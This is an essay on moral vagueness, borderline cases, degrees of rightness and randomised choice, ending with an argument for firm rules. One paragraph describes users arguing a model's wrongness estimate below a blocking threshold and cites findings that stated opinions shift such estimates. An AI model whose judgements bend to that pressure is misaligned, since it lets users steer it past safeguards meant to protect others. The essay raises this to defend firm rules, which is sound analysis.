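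*Moral Compass*, a benchmark that Aijaz, Batra and colleagues published at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2025, uses thresholds that vary by field and by act. It scores an act by a weighted sum of its consequences, the principles it upholds or violates, and the agent's intention. An act is right if its score is above a threshold *t*, wrong if it is below −*t*, and "morally grey" in between. Each field has a default threshold, chosen with help from ethicists, which is lower in fields with well-documented rules, such as bioethics. The threshold rises from this default with the spread of the act's three weighted factors, which widens the grey area.

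They illustrate this with the trolley problem, using the default for medical ethics:

| Act | Score | Default | Adjustment | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing five people | −0.59 | 0.2 | 0.1955 | 0.3955 | wrong |
| Sacrificing one person | −0.23 | 0.2 | 0.0585 | 0.2585 | grey |

With the default alone, sacrificing one person would also have counted as wrong, so the adjustment changed the verdict. But the adjustment doesn't measure moral conflict very well. The printed figures match the spread of the three factors only if one ignores their plus and minus signs. An act with a very good intention and equally bad consequences could then get hardly any adjustment, although that kind of conflict makes a case hard. Keeping the signs would widen both grey areas, to about 0.49 and 0.36, without changing either verdict here.

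These thresholds also don't depend on how bad a mistake would be. The label "grey" doesn't help the person at the lever, who must choose where the trolley goes. The scores are more useful, since −0.23 is better than −0.59 whatever the threshold.

### Borderline cases

Some choices are hard even when everyone knows the facts. In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) imagines a community with no customs about how late a noisy party may go on. Noise is clearly permissible at 8 pm and clearly impermissible at 3 am, but there seems to be no exact millisecond in between when it becomes wrong. A party that is noisy until 11.30 pm is a borderline case.

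The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield describes a similar series of abortions. Cheryl and her partner would prefer not to have a child because they would miss a holiday with friends. Schoenfield assumes that an abortion for this reason is permissible after one day of pregnancy and impermissible after nine months. If each abortion in the series happens a day, a minute or a second later than the one before, there seems to be no first impermissible one. But if one more second never makes a permissible abortion impermissible, then the last abortion is as permissible as the first. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning seems to show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap.

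Vagueness is different from ordinary moral uncertainty. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, notes that people may be unsure whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible because they don't know which moral theory is true or when personhood begins. They may also be unsure because "permissible" is vague, and they could remain unsure even after answering those questions.

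How to act in a borderline case depends partly on what vagueness is. Epistemicists believe that there is a sharp line but we can't know where it is, and *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends this view for morality. If they are right, a host who wonders whether to turn the music down at 11.30 can have a credence that leaving it up is wrong, and weigh the neighbours' sleep against the guests' fun. On most other views, there is no hidden line for the host to have a credence about.

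Many philosophers think vagueness comes from language, because we have never settled exactly which acts "permissible" applies to. Schoenfield thinks people who believe that moral truths don't depend on our opinions can't accept this as a full explanation. She imagines that a linguist brings Cheryl survey data on how the community uses the word "permissible". Cheryl and her partner study the data and conclude that the abortion is permissible, which seems an absurd way to settle the question. Wen answers that such data might show what the word means without showing whether this particular abortion fits the meaning. Neither of them gives a reason to think that a 50% vote share makes an act borderline, or that a 70% share settles a borderline case.

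Dougherty asks why we shouldn't just pick arbitrarily when a case is borderline, as a donkey between two identical bales of hay would do well to. Moral choices differ from the donkey's because they affect other people, and we want to be able to give those people a reason. Dougherty suggests that this is why people like to toss a coin when two claims are equally good. Everyone can see that the coin was arbitrary, while a person who claims to have picked arbitrarily may have favoured themselves, perhaps without noticing. Often we also can't tell whether a case is borderline at all, since the edges of the borderline area are vague too.

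Communities can also remove some borderline cases by agreement. If all the residents agree that parties may be noisy until midnight but no later, a party until 11.30 becomes clearly permissible. According to Dougherty, this is because each resident has a claim to peace and quiet and is free to waive it. But Cheryl's neighbours can't settle the status of a foetus this way, because they wouldn't be waiving claims of their own.

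### Choosing among acts that are partly right

An act can also be somewhat right and somewhat wrong without being a borderline case of anything. Peterson considers several rules for choosing among such acts. The most liberal permits any act that isn't entirely wrong. A stricter one permits only acts that are right to the highest degree. Peterson himself thinks you should choose at random, with probabilities that reflect how right each act is, so if one act is right to degree 0.6 and the other to degree 0.4, you should choose the first with probability 0.6.

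Take his example of wellbeing and equality, and suppose that act B is right to degree 0.9 and acts A and C to degree 0.5. These degrees add up to 1.9, so to turn them into probabilities we can divide each by 1.9:

| Rule | A (0.5) | B (0.9) | C (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything not entirely wrong | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The most right | not allowed | required | not allowed |
| Random choice | 26% | 47% | 26% |

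The liberal rule makes little use of the degrees, since it treats an act that is right to degree 0.01 just like one that is right to degree 0.99. Random choice does use them, but a person who followed it here would, more often than not, do something only half right when a much better act was available.

Aleksander Domosławski makes this objection with a die. One bet pays a dollar if you roll a 5 or a 6, so it is worth a third of a dollar on average. Another pays a dollar if you roll anything from 1 to 4, and is worth two-thirds. If you choose between them at random, in proportion to their value, your expected winnings are

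1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9 of a dollar.

If you always choose the better bet, your chances of winning are 2/3. A gradualist could reply that a bet has a single goal, money, while a moral conflict involves several goals that we can't exchange for one another. But the problem is worse in a rescue. If saving a drowning child is right only to degree 0.99, as in Domosławski's earlier example, then a person who chooses at random, weighted by degree of rightness, will on average leave one such child in a hundred to drown.

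Peterson thinks that the advantages of random choice appear when choices come in sequence. Suppose you can save a child by using one person as a means, which is right to degree 0.99, or by using two people, which is right to degree 0.98. If you take the second option, you face the same choice again with another child. Someone who always does what is most right takes the first option and saves only one child. It would be better to take the second option and keep saving children.

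Domosławski replies that the degrees in this example are incorrect. If using two people puts you in a position to save more children, those children's wellbeing should count towards how right the act is, especially since Peterson holds that every person is a separate source of moral demands. Once we include them, the second option is more right, and the stricter rule gives the correct answer. Random choice also isn't much of an improvement. With degrees so close together, you would stop at each step with a probability of about one half and save two children on average, while someone who kept choosing the second option would save many more.

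Domosławski also objects to choosing at random when the same kind of choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose Mick, a murderer, goes into a machine, and Nick comes out. The machine has changed him so much that there is no fact about whether Nick is the same person as Mick. It is clearly wrong to punish the innocent and clearly wrong to let murderers go free, so it is indeterminate whether we should punish Nick. If many people like Nick come before us and we choose at random, we will punish some and release others. We are then certain to have done wrong, because it was wrong to release any of them if they are the original murderers, and wrong to punish any if they aren't. If we had treated them all alike, there would be no fact about whether we had done wrong.

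This argument assumes that the question of identity has the same answer in every case. If the answer could differ from person to person, treating everyone alike would not provide that guarantee. But the assumption is reasonable for people who have come out of the same machine in the same condition, and it applies outside science fiction too. A school would be unfair if it held a lottery to decide which of two identical cases of borderline cheating to punish, even if a teacher could defend either decision.

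The case for randomising is stronger when a benefit can't be divided. If two people have equally good claims to one kidney, a coin toss gives each a chance. If the benefit can be divided, there is no need for chance. A donor torn between two causes can split the money between them, and some philosophers think the split should match the donor's credences.

### Why keep a firm line?

Peterson exempts courts from his own rule. When the law doesn't determine how a judge should decide a case, he thinks the judge should follow precedent, so that the court treats like cases alike, as Aristotle recommended. He concludes that if there is no precedent, it is indeterminate what the judge ought to do. He doesn't recommend drawing lots, which could give opposite verdicts to two defendants who did the same thing in the same circumstances, and neither could find out why.

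Besides equal treatment, predictability is a reason to use a binary rule even if wrongness comes in degrees. A resident planning a party can follow the rule "no noise after midnight" without estimating how tired the neighbours are, and the neighbours know when they are entitled to complain. Midnight has no more moral significance than 11:50. But, as Dougherty reports, T. M. Scanlon argues that when a community needs some principle and several would be reasonable, it is wrong to break the generally accepted one just because it suits you. An arbitrary line can therefore create a real obligation. Precedent has a similar effect in law, where a court's decision binds later courts. Dougherty notes that we have no moral authorities with that power, so a company that draws a line for its software determines what the software will do without settling what is right.

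Firm lines are also harder to bargain over. If the host may keep the music on for as long as it is only slightly wrong, a guest can keep asking for five more minutes, each time correctly pointing out that five minutes make hardly any difference. The guest is using the reasoning of the sorites paradox to negotiate. A rule against any noise after midnight blocks this argument, because the host can refuse without showing that the next five minutes are worse than the last.

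Probabilities are open to the same pressure. If software blocks any request with a probability of wrongness above 0.1, a user can get a request through by arguing the estimate down from 0.15 to 0.09. Tests by Atwell and colleagues showed that users can shift a model's estimate just by stating an opinion. A flat prohibition on, say, helping to make a weapon leaves less to argue about, although a user can still dispute whether a request falls under it.

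A firm rule gets some cases wrong that careful judgement would get right. Whether the rule is still worth having depends on how good that judgement would be in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases. Judging each case on its merits gives the wrong answer in 2% of cases when nobody is trying to influence the result, but in 20% when somebody is. If *f* is the fraction of cases with such pressure, case-by-case judgement has an error rate of 2% + 18% × *f*, so the rule makes fewer errors when *f* is above one-sixth. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors made under pressure are the worst ones, as they may well be when people are seeking help with something dangerous, the rule is worth having at a much smaller *f*.

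A decision can use a firm line for one part and degrees for another. A criminal court finds a defendant guilty or not guilty, and a judge can then fit the sentence to the seriousness of the crime. A platform can likewise ban everyone who crosses a fixed line and make the ban longer for worse offences.
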